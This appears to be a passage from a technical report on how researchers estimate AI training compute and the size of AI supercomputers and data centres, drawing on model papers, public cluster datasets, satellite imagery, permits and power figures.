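6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. This is so close to the estimate that Meta probably used the same formula, in which case its figure doesn't confirm the estimate.

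The chip time comes from Meta's model card, a short document describing a model. Microsoft's copy of the card in an online catalogue, *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips for the 405B model, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 16 bits without sparsity, so the chips could have performed 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed.

Meta reported a utilization of 43% on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384 chips. When it trained on very long passages, utilization fell to 38%. At 41%, the chip-time estimate is

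1.11 × 10¹¹ × 989 × 10¹² × 0.41 = 4.50 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 19% more than the count of operations. Using 38% or 43% would make the difference 10% or 25%.

Interruptions probably explain part of the gap. The run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, mostly because of confirmed or suspected hardware faults, and Meta wrote that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. The utilization figures seem to describe the chips only during active training. If the GPU-hours include the lost time, the chip-time estimate should be up to a tenth lower, which would make it at least 4.1 × 10²⁵.

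The rest of the difference could come from attention. In a published speed test of the same model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one passage of 8,192 tokens, while the short formula gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶. Adding the missing 9% raises the operation count to about 4.1 × 10²⁵, so the two results differ by 9% at most. The comparison is fair only if Meta also included attention when it calculated utilization, as is common.

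Such close agreement is partly luck. Near the end of training, Meta used about 800 billion tokens in long passages, and it isn't clear whether the 15.6 trillion includes them. If not, the estimate from the short formula would rise by 5%, and the extra attention computation would raise it further. The GPU-hours may also include some of the later training that turned the model into a chat assistant. These uncertainties are small compared with the guesses needed for most papers. When a paper discloses enough detail, the two methods can agree to within about 20% before any corrections.

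### From a training run to a machine

A record of the most powerful hardware needs the size of the machine, which analysts can estimate by rearranging the chip-time formula:

chips ≈ training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds)

Suppose a company reports a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run took 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, on chips with a peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 40% utilization, each chip performed 3.42 × 10²¹ FLOP. The company would have needed about 146,000 chips. Assuming a different duration, peak speed or utilization can change this number considerably.

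| Length of run | Utilization | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 30% | 195,000 |
| 100 days | 40% | 146,000 |
| 100 days | 50% | 117,000 |
| 60 days | 40% | 244,000 |
| 180 days | 40% | 81,000 |

Training at 8 bits would halve all these numbers. The length of the run is often the most important unknown, since developers can train for two months or six.

Llama 3.1 405B shows how far off such an estimate can be. Someone who knew only the training total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumed 100 days at 40% utilization, would conclude that Meta had used about 11,000 H100s. Meta used up to 16,384, in a cluster of about 24,600, so the estimate is about a third too low for the run and less than half the size of the cluster.

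When a paper gives enough detail to calculate how long a training run lasted, dividing the total compute by that duration gives the machine's average speed. Meta's run used 30.84 million GPU-hours, which would take 78 days on 16,384 chips, so it averaged about 5.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, including interruptions. Papers are particularly good evidence because they show how much computing a machine did for AI, as well as its capacity.

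### How researchers built the datasets

After OpenAI's article, other groups collected estimates from many more papers. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) studied how strongly progress on standard AI tests depended on computing power. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered a longer history of important systems. Epoch AI now maintains a database of notable models. These datasets differ in what they include and in how accurate their estimates are meant to be.

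| Dataset | What it includes | Stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time | Within a factor of 2 to 3 |
| OpenAI, 2019 addendum | 10 papers from before 2012 | Within a factor of about 10 |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | 1,058 papers, covering five standard tests | Less precise where it uses hardware data |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 123 "milestone" systems | Mostly within a factor of about 2 |
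| Epoch AI, current | Models that Epoch AI considers notable | Within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, depending on the entry |

OpenAI included a system only if its paper gave enough information for an estimate, and nobody can tell how many were left out for lack of it. For most of the 15 systems, Amodei and Hernandez could count operations, and in most cases they also checked with the papers' authors. They measured the compute used for a single model because they considered it more relevant to how capable the best models are than the speed of one GPU or the capacity of the biggest data center.

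They also listed six influential results that used little compute, which they left out of the main analysis. The Transformer used the most of the six, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, used roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days in the same year, judging by the 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet in the article's title. This gap doesn't reflect the two papers' importance to later AI, so a dataset of high-compute results is a poor guide to which research mattered.

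For the 2019 addendum, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI went back to the perceptron, a simple neural network from 1959. Many old papers gave few details about the computers used, so where possible the team reprogrammed the models and counted their operations automatically. This method can recover the size of a calculation when the hardware is unknown, but not the machine's speed, because a small computer running for a month may perform as many operations as a large one running for a day.

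Thompson and colleagues chose papers by subject instead of by fame. They looked for results on five tests of image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and recognizing names in text. Many of the papers gave no details of their computing. The team also looked at two other sets of images and a speech recognition test, but too few of those papers reported enough to analyze a trend. Outside image classification, few papers gave enough detail to calculate even the operations in a single forward pass.

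Hardware details were more common, so the team calculated what it called the "hardware burden", the number of processors multiplied by their speed and the training time. The formula doesn't account for utilization. If the speed is a chip's rated peak, the result is the most work the hardware could have done. At 40% utilization, that would be 2.5 times the work it actually did. This difference matters less for comparing papers than for combining the results with estimates from other datasets.

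The hardware reported in a paper also sets a minimum for what AI researchers had at the time. AlexNet used two GPUs, and five years later an image network called ResNeXt-101 used eight for over ten days. By 2019, according to Thompson and colleagues, NoisyStudent was training on about 1,000 of Google's TPUs for six days.

Sevilla and colleagues had stricter rules for which systems counted as important. A system had to learn from data, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also needed more than 1,000 citations, clear historical importance, an especially large improvement in performance, or a notable practical use. Too little time had passed to apply these rules to systems from 2020 onward, so the team used its own judgment for those. It found candidates through literature reviews, earlier datasets, highly cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals.

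Their accuracy figure comes from applying both methods to a few papers, where the estimates differed by up to about a factor of two. To allow for this, they repeatedly multiplied each estimate by a random number between one half and two when calculating their trends. The comparison covers only papers with enough information for both methods, so it may understate the error for papers with less.

For early decades, the small number of systems is a bigger problem. The main analysis contains only 19 systems from 1952 to 2009, about one every three years, and only ten of them set a record for training compute. If the dataset lacks one large project, the record could be wrong for several years. The team cautioned against fitting trends to record-setting systems because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the results. The choice of systems also affects estimates for the period after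 2012. Training compute doubled every 3.4 months among the systems in OpenAI's analysis, while the larger dataset gives a doubling time of nearly six months.

Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each entry in its database. "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The 90% range for a speculative estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore runs from about 3 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a chip count calculated from it would have the same thousandfold range. The "speculative" label mostly covers models whose makers publish no figures. Each label describes the least certain of an entry's compute, parameters and training data, so the compute estimate is sometimes more certain than its label suggests.

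The database counts one multiply-and-add as two FLOP and makes no adjustment for precision. For older programs that worked with whole numbers, Epoch AI counts whole-number operations instead. If developers built a new model from an existing one, the total includes the existing model's training. Fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a finished model, has a separate column. These choices are reasonable for measuring the work behind a model, but they can mislead someone looking for the machine, because the total may combine runs by different organizations on different hardware.

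### How often papers disclose their hardware

The best recent evidence on disclosure comes from research on language. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the GPUs mentioned in 13,921 papers from the field's three leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. On 400 papers that people had also read, the model scored 0.93 out of 1 for identifying the GPU type and 0.88 for identifying both type and number.

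Almost half the papers, 49.6%, named at least one GPU model that the team could look up, but only 38.5% also gave the number of GPUs. Disclosure improved over the period:

| | 2020 | 2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a GPU model | about 30% | 57% | 49.6% |
| Names a model and gives the number | about 15% | 49% | 38.5% |

The chip-time method also requires the length of time the chips ran, and the team's measure leaves out GPU-hours, so probably fewer than 38.5% of papers provide everything the method requires. The count-of-operations method could still cover some of the others, since it requires no hardware details.

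Papers that don't report their hardware might describe work done on unusually large or small machines. Chen and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that, after controlling for year, conference and topic, the type of organization was a weak predictor of whether a paper reported its GPUs. This makes a large bias between universities and companies less likely, but it doesn't rule out a bias within each group, and it doesn't cover projects that never led to a paper.

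Among papers with usable figures, the median hardware had a peak of about 91 × 10¹² FLOP/s in 2020 and 1,248 × 10¹² in 2025, the equivalent of four A100s. In the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, academics also most often had four GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number reported nine or more GPUs. From 2020 to 2023, the top fifth of papers each year accounted for at least 83.9% of reported capacity. Even complete disclosure at these conferences would mostly improve the record of typical hardware. A single run like Meta's used thousands of times as many chips as the median paper, so the record of the largest hardware depends on a few papers from large companies.

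### What a paper leaves out

Selecting systems by citations or improvements in performance favors training runs that worked. If a company trained a very large model, found it disappointing and never wrote about it, the run would be missing from every dataset described here. Sevilla and colleagues also acknowledged having less information on closed commercial systems, and they listed undisclosed large models as one possible reason the growth of the largest systems appeared to slow after 2016.

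For systems that do appear, the usual compute figure leaves out trial runs. Sevilla and colleagues recorded only the final run because papers often don't report the others. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* likewise defines compute as the operations needed to train the final version.

The amount of compute this omits varies by project. To choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained smaller models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. Even a hundred runs at the top of that range would have added less than 3% to the main run. The two smaller models released alongside the 405B model took 8.5 million GPU-hours, equal to another 27% of the main run's GPU-hours. Meta also ran experiments on the mix of training data and several rounds of later training. The published total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP includes none of this additional compute.

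Papers also appear after the hardware they describe was in use. Meta's paper appeared in July 2024, but a 78-day run must have begun by early May. A record based on publication dates will therefore date each machine somewhat late, which can matter when the largest known machine changes several times in a year.

A company's cluster may be larger than the training figures in its paper suggest. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions only in a footnote that Meta used up to 16,000 of the cluster's 24,000 GPUs. The paper also says that Meta trained the smaller models on hardware with a different type of network, so it had at least one other cluster. If the paper had reported just the 16,000 GPUs used in a single run, readers could safely have treated that number only as a minimum for the size of Meta's largest cluster.

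## Counting AI supercomputers from public records

A paper about a model reveals a machine only if someone trained the model on it and described the hardware. Researchers can also look for the machines directly, because owners announce them, journalists write about them and some operators enter them in public rankings. The Top500 has ranked supercomputers since 1993, but many of the largest AI machines of recent years don't appear on it, so researchers can't rely on it alone to find the most powerful hardware used for AI at each date.

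### Why the Top500 isn't enough

The Top500 list ranks computers by their speed on LINPACK, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. Its organizers get much of their information from manufacturers, experts and others who answer a questionnaire, according to the list's *Introduction and Objectives*. They try to check the results, and they accept only general-purpose systems, meaning computers that can solve a range of scientific problems.

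Taking part is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues give several reasons why companies often decline. Running LINPACK ties up a machine and its engineers when they could be training AI models or serving customers. A company that wants publicity can instead write a blog post that is vague about the number and size of its systems. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to attract less scrutiny and avoid US sanctions.

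LINPACK is also a poor measure of speed on AI work because it uses 64-bit arithmetic. This mattered less when a chip's speeds at different precisions rose together. Then chipmakers added circuits for multiplying low-precision matrices, and low-precision speeds rose far above 64-bit speeds. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud supercomputer with GPUs, is about 1.3 times as fast on LINPACK as Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. At 8 bits, Eagle's peak speed is nearly seven times Fugaku's, at 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second compared with 4.3 × 10¹⁸.

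Two newer tests, HPL-MxP and MLPerf, reflect AI work better, but few operators have adopted them. MLPerf also relies on voluntary entries, so it has the same kind of gaps.

### What Pilz and colleagues counted

Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it contained AI chips, stood on a single campus and, when it opened, had at least 1% of the performance of the most powerful AI supercomputer known at that date. They compared systems by their highest peak performance at 32-, 16- or 8-bit precision.

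The threshold for inclusion rises as the leading machine grows. It was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025. A cluster of 1,500 H100s would qualify if it opened in July 2024, but not if it opened the following March. A rising threshold suits a study of leading systems, but it makes the number of new systems per year hard to interpret.

It is usually clear whether a processor is an AI chip. The team accepted every suitable chip in an existing dataset of machine-learning hardware and checked other chips for features such as low-precision arithmetic, circuits for matrix multiplication and fast memory. The team was unsure about Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese supercomputer with about 108,000 processors. Its processors mainly do the work of ordinary central processors, but they support 16-bit arithmetic, and the machine was among the ten most powerful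 of its time. The team decided to include it.

That decision affects which system holds the record. The team's list of the leading system each June gives OceanLight for 2021, with 5.95 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. If its processors don't count as AI chips, a different system held the record that year.

The campus rule was a compromise too. Pilz and colleagues considered counting only the chips in one building, but a well-connected system can fill several. They considered counting all the chips within two or five miles of each other, but seldom knew a machine's exact location. The most natural definition would be any set of chips that can train one large model together, wherever they are. Applying it would require network details that owners almost never publish.

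For the same reason, the dataset includes clusters whose networks may be too slow for large training runs. The team argues that an owner can upgrade the network for roughly 10% to 20% of the system's total cost. The entry therefore fairly describes what the owner could soon have, but it may overstate what the machine could do when it opened.

### How the search worked

The team ran automated Google searches for each 12-day period from January 2019 to March 2025, using nine search terms, including "AI supercomputer", "GPU cluster" and "H100 cluster". It collected up to 160 results per period, or about 30,000 over 188 periods. Using short periods probably helped, since a single search covering six years would mostly return pages about the best-known machines. The team also searched country by country for each year, with terms such as "Albania AI supercomputer".

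These searches led to more than 20,000 websites. A program extracted the text, and GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, listed every cluster a page mentioned, with the type and number of chips if the page gave them. The team merged repeated mentions, which left about 2,500 possible systems. It then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find more sources on each one before people checked the candidates by hand. A member of Epoch AI's staff rechecked more than 500 important entries, concentrating on systems that were especially large for their time, most Chinese systems and any outliers.

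The team searched every Top500 list from June 2014 to November 2024 for machines with AI chips. The lists usually give the number of cores in a machine's accelerators, not the number of chips, so the team divided by the number of cores in each chip. This method gave the right answers for machines whose chip counts the team already knew. Other entries came from MLPerf results, a marketplace for renting GPUs, newsletters and Epoch AI's database of notable models.

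A search like this favors machines that someone wanted to publicize. It may also slightly favor NVIDIA hardware, because three of the nine search terms named NVIDIA chips. Some announcements also give only vague chip counts. Amazon described a type of cluster as having "more than 4,000" A100s, and the cloud company Vultr advertised thousands of AMD's MI300X chips. For these, the team estimated a number and explained its reasoning in a note.

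Opening dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI considers a machine operational once someone can run a job on at least 80% of it, but owners rarely announce when that happens. The dataset therefore uses the first date a source confirms the machine was running, which is often a few weeks or months late. An owner can also announce a machine before it is ready, which would make the recorded date too early.

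### Systems in China

Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched separately for systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. Pilz and colleagues share the details of this search only on request, because some Chinese websites lost information or turned into malware sites after public reports cited them.

Chinese announcements were often hard to use. Many left out the type and number of chips, or gave a speed without the numerical precision. Some gave a combined figure for a "computing zone" with several campuses, and others counted server racks, which the team couldn't easily convert into chips. Owners elsewhere also leave out or obscure these details, but less often. The team still estimates that it found 10% to 20% of China's capacity, similar to its estimate for the whole world.

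In the public version of the dataset, Epoch AI hides the names of Chinese systems, removes the links to their sources, and rounds their numbers to one significant figure. A machine listed at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s could have a speed anywhere from 9.5 × 10¹⁸ to 1.5 × 10¹⁹, so it can't be ranked against machines of similar speed. In one public version, about two-fifths of the entries (196 of 482) have no source link, and most of those are probably Chinese. Outsiders can't check these entries unless Epoch AI gives them access to the full data.

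### From 726 systems to 389

The full dataset had 825 entries. Pilz and colleagues removed 99, mostly for being too small, and described the other 726 as AI supercomputers. They removed many more before calculating trends.

| Reason for removal | Entries removed | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| Too small or otherwise outside the definition | 99 | 726 |
| Possible duplicate | 92 | 634 |
| Not clearly a single cluster on one campus | 36 | 598 |
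| Certainty below "likely" | 15 | 583 |
| Planned, but not yet operating in March 2025 | 113 | 470 |
| Opened before 2019 | 81 | 389 |

The comparison of countries and sectors uses all 470 supercomputers in operation. Growth among the largest systems is measured using only the 57 that opened in 2019 or later and ranked in the top ten at the time.

The certainty label records how likely a cluster is to exist roughly as its entry describes. Pilz and colleagues call the final 389 systems "confirmed operational", but the filter accepts entries labeled "likely" as well as "confirmed". Details on an official government website are enough for a "confirmed" label.

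Duplicates can arise when an owner announces a cluster without naming it and a supplier later describes what seems to be the same machine. If the team thought there was more than about a 25% chance that a machine was already in the dataset, it marked the entry as a possible duplicate and kept whichever entry had more information. Because this threshold is low, some of the 92 removed entries are probably separate machines, so the filter is more likely to exclude a machine than to count one twice.

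Upgrades cause a similar problem. Epoch AI creates a new entry when a cluster's performance rises by more than 20% or its owner replaces most of the chips. The team links the two entries and leaves out the old one when it adds up totals. A list of record holders can still include the same site several times, once for each stage.

The single-campus filter could change which system ranks first. In 2023 Amazon announced clusters of 20,000 H100s but didn't say whether the chips would be on one campus, so Pilz and colleagues left them out. Their leading system in June 2023 was Frontier, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with a 16-bit peak of 1.44 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Twenty thousand H100s have a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so if Amazon opened a cluster of that size on one campus that year, it was more powerful than Frontier.

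### Calculating the speed of Summit and Frontier

When the owner doesn't report a speed, the team calculates it from the chips. Each of Summit's 27,648 NVIDIA V100s has a 16-bit peak of 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the machine's peak was

27,648 × 125 × 10¹² = 3.46 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

The footnote that lists Summit at 3.5 × 10¹⁹ has the wrong exponent. The team's list of leading systems gives Summit about 3.5 × 10¹⁸, and Colossus's 1.98 × 10²⁰ is 57 times that.

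The calculation depends on choosing the right speed for the chip. The figure of 125 trillion assumes that programs use the V100's matrix circuits. Without them, the chip's 16-bit peak is about a quarter as high.

A system's size in H100-equivalents also depends on the precision used to compare it with an H100. Frontier counts as 14,566 H100s in the paper's list of leading systems but 7,283 in Epoch AI's database. The paper divides Frontier's 16-bit speed by an H100's 16-bit speed. The database divides Frontier's highest speed at any of the three precisions by an H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. Frontier's peak speed is the same at 8 bits as at 16, so the database's figure is half the paper's.

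The choice of precision can change which machine ranks first. Frontier leads the paper's 16-bit list in both June 2022 and June 2023. But Epoch AI's database, which ranks machines by their highest speed at any of the three precisions, puts Frontier second when that machine opened in May 2022, with 92% of the peak speed of the Microsoft cluster on which OpenAI probably trained GPT-4. The Microsoft cluster's chips were presumably faster at 8 bits than at 16.

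Pilz and colleagues note that few developers trained models at 8 bits in the early 2020s, so the 16-bit ranking better shows what the two machines could do for AI training in 2022. A record of machines used mainly for AI would still list the Microsoft cluster rather than Frontier, because Frontier's owner built it for science.

Estimates of hardware cost are much rougher. The team multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the rest of each server, by 1.23 for the network between servers, and by 0.85 for a bulk discount. This gives $967 million for Frontier, but the reported cost is $600 million, or about $620 million in 2025 dollars. National laboratories may negotiate larger discounts than the formula assumes. The team estimates that the true cost is within a factor of three of its figure in 90% of cases, so price is not a reliable way to check the size of a machine.

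### The test against known training runs

Pilz and colleagues checked how many important machines they had missed by looking for the hardware behind the 25 largest training runs in Epoch AI's database of notable models as of March 1, 2025. They found a matching system for about half of the runs. Their list of runs shows how strong the matches were for each developer.

| Developer | Runs | System known from other sources | System known only from reports of the run | Plausible system, no confirmation | No system found |
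|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| xAI | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mistral | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inflection | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chinese developers | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Others | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 25 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 13 |

"About half" overstates the search's success. Three of the 12 matches are in the dataset only because someone described the hardware when reporting the training run, so they are not evidence that a search for machines would have found that hardware. In three other cases, the developer probably used a system in the dataset, but no public source confirms it.

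Even the remaining six matches involve only a few machines. Three are for versions of Llama that Meta trained, or presumably trained, on one of two similar clusters. The other three pair Grok-3 with Colossus, GPT-4 with the Microsoft cluster, and Mistral Large with the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The team describes the last two as only likely.

Most of the gaps concern how companies use their hardware. Google designs its own TPUs, installs them in its own data centers and publishes little about their locations. NVIDIA and AMD, by contrast, sell chips to many customers and benefit from publicity about large installations. The dataset includes several Google systems, but the team doubts that Google trained Gemini 1.5 Pro on any of them. Gemini 1.0 doesn't fit a single entry because Google reportedly trained it across several campuses.

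Rented clusters are hard to trace because the owner and the user are different companies. A cloud company may advertise a type of cluster without naming its customers, and an AI developer may announce a model without naming the data center. xAI trained Grok-2 on Oracle's cloud. The dataset contains an Oracle cluster of H100s that fits the description, but nobody has confirmed that Grok-2 was trained on it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rely heavily on cloud companies, account for six of the 13 runs without a match.

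The team repeated the test with the 25 largest Chinese training runs and reported plausible systems for 16, or about two-thirds. Eight of these matches are unconfirmed, and four come only from reports of the run itself. That leaves four matches, fewer than in the worldwide test.

Finding hardware for about half of the largest runs is still much better than the team's estimated coverage of 10% to 20% of total capacity, plausibly because companies have more reason to publicize their biggest machine than their tenth biggest. This helps in compiling a record of the largest hardware, but such a record needs one particular machine at each date, and a single omission can make it wrong for a year or more. Pilz and colleagues couldn't tell whether this had happened at the start of their own series, where several systems from 2017 and 2018 were far above the later trend. Those systems may really have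 been the largest until 2021, or the team may have missed bigger ones.

Counts from public records also depend greatly on how hard people search. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm's publishing arm, tracked 460,904 H100, H200 and GH200 chips in operating clusters. Pilz and colleagues had already found about 830,000 H100s and H200s by March 2025. The two groups may have used different rules for inclusion, but both counted 200,000 chips for Colossus, which is 43% of Air Street's total and 24% of Pilz and colleagues'. Colossus is easy to find because it is the largest and most famous machine, and the difference between the counts comes from the other clusters.

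### Changes to the dataset since 2025

Epoch AI changed some of the rules when it continued the dataset as GPU Clusters. For machines that opened after 2024, it replaced the rising 1% threshold with a fixed one of 1,000 H100-equivalents, so recent entries can be very small compared with the leaders. It also changed its power estimates, lowering the multiplier applied to the chips' own power to account for servers' other components from 2.03 to 1.82. This reduces a typical estimate by about 10%.

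Epoch AI has since deprecated the dataset and directs readers to a newer database of AI data centers, which began in November 2025 with 13 of the largest sites in the United States (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By September 16, 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*). Epoch AI puts the share for December 3 at 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Even the low end is above the old dataset's 10% to 20%, largely because the new database uses satellite images and permits as well as announcements.

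Pilz and colleagues tried to count clusters that could work as one system on one campus. Epoch AI's new database instead groups nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometers of each other, if they have the same hardware owner or facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. One entry might therefore contain several clusters that never work on the same task. If someone joined the two datasets into one series, the change of unit could cause part of any jump between them.

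Published estimates also change. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI reduced its figure for Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, from 89,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists such revisions by date, so readers can check whether a figure in an older article is still current. Unlike the old dataset's entries for upgraded machines, which record new hardware, the Horinger revision changed the estimate of what was already there.

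## Estimating data centers from images, permits and power

A company can keep quiet about its chips, but a large data center needs land, electricity and equipment to remove heat. Satellites can photograph much of this, and local governments often publish the permits. Epoch AI's data center database uses this evidence to estimate the size of sites whose owners have given vague figures or none. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how staff find a site, estimate its electrical capacity from visible equipment and paperwork, and convert that capacity into a number of chips.

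The intermediate quantity in these estimates is IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, measured in megawatts (MW). A site's total capacity is larger because it also covers cooling, lighting and losses in the power supply.

### Finding the site

Most searches start with a tip from a company announcement, a news article, a social media post or another database. Epoch AI learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. Once staff knew the county, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. A search can also turn up other sites, as when staff found Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

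From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by a combination of three features. Modern AI hardware gives off so much heat that cooling equipment usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where it appears as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators stand in rows along the building, and a substation, which connects the site to the electricity grid, is usually nearby. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a big building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

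Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten meters per pixel, show land clearing and new buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images at 30 centimeters per pixel or better, and a recent one can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

The imagery analyst who wrote the Federation's report, and who worked on Epoch AI's database, doubts that anyone can reliably find even very large data centers without already knowing where they are. If so, the method still depends on somebody mentioning a site, and it shares some of the bias of a search through announcements. But a passing mention may be enough. Google publishes little about where its chips are, yet Epoch AI starts its series of the largest sites by computing power in August 2024 with a Google data center at Papillion, which it puts at 80,000 H100-equivalents.

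### From cooling equipment to power

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an owner has to install enough cooling to match the hardware's power. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's cooling capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. It then calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

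total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

An image of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. The model puts the towers' combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, every 3 gallons per minute carry away about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, for a total of 212 MW.

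According to the product specifications, the true cooling capacity can be as much as twice or as little as half the figure from Epoch AI's model, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, but this is a weak test because staff had tuned the model with the same reference figures. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that means a range of 357 to 700 MW.

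Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, staff mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The cooling model then gave an estimate of 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

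### Permits and utility records

Data centers normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists each generator and its capacity. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, since many owners want enough backup to keep everything running. Some install much less, however, and Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name. But owners can change these plans, and many local governments don't put the applications online.

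Utilities are another source. In July 2024, the utility in Memphis, Tennessee, marked two substations for xAI's Colossus on a satellite image: an existing 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one. Later images showed a third substation about as large as the second, so an analyst could guess that it would also supply about 150 MW. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the utility announced in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 MW and had requested another 150 MW, for which a substation was under construction.

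At that date, grid records alone would have badly understated the machine's size. Even if all 150 MW had gone to computing hardware, that was enough for only about 108,000 H100s, and xAI had been running about 200,000 chips since February. Gas turbines on the site presumably supplied the rest, but the permits understated their number too. The Federation's report says the authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines, but photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

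Combining sources makes such gaps easier to notice. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center where OpenAI uses chips owned by Oracle, Epoch AI had six figures for total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from its own models. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

### From power to chips

To convert power to chips, Epoch AI uses the formula

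chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers the memory, networking and ordinary processors that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside those servers. NVIDIA rates an H100 at 0.7 kilowatts, and the two overheads roughly double that figure. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives 278 megawatts for 200,000 chips in February 2025, or 1.39 kilowatts per chip.

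People often describe the same machine as having 200,000 chips and 300 MW, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. What that ratio means depends on what the 300 MW includes. If it is all IT power, it would run 216,000 chips at 1.39 kilowatts each. If it also has to cover cooling, it would run 180,000 chips at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 154,000 at 1.4.

Newer chips cause a bigger error. Colossus 2, a second Memphis site belonging to the same company, now called SpaceXAI, uses NVIDIA's later B200 and B300 chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes the chip counts from SpaceX's S-1, a filing submitted to US regulators before selling shares to the public. The filing lists a first cluster of about 110,000 chips with 210 MW, a second of 110,000 with 220 MW, and a further expansion of at least 220,000 with over 400 MW. Epoch AI interprets these power figures as covering the AI servers alone and multiplies them by 1.14,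 which gives 946 MW for all three.

| Hardware | IT power, MW | Chips | Kilowatts per chip | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, February 2025 | 278 | 200,000 | 1.39 | 720 |
| B200s added to Colossus 1, July 2025 | 62 | 30,000 | 2.07 | 1,230 |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 239 | 110,000 | 2.17 | 1,160 |
| Colossus 2, June 2026 | 946 | 440,000 | 2.15 | 1,180 |

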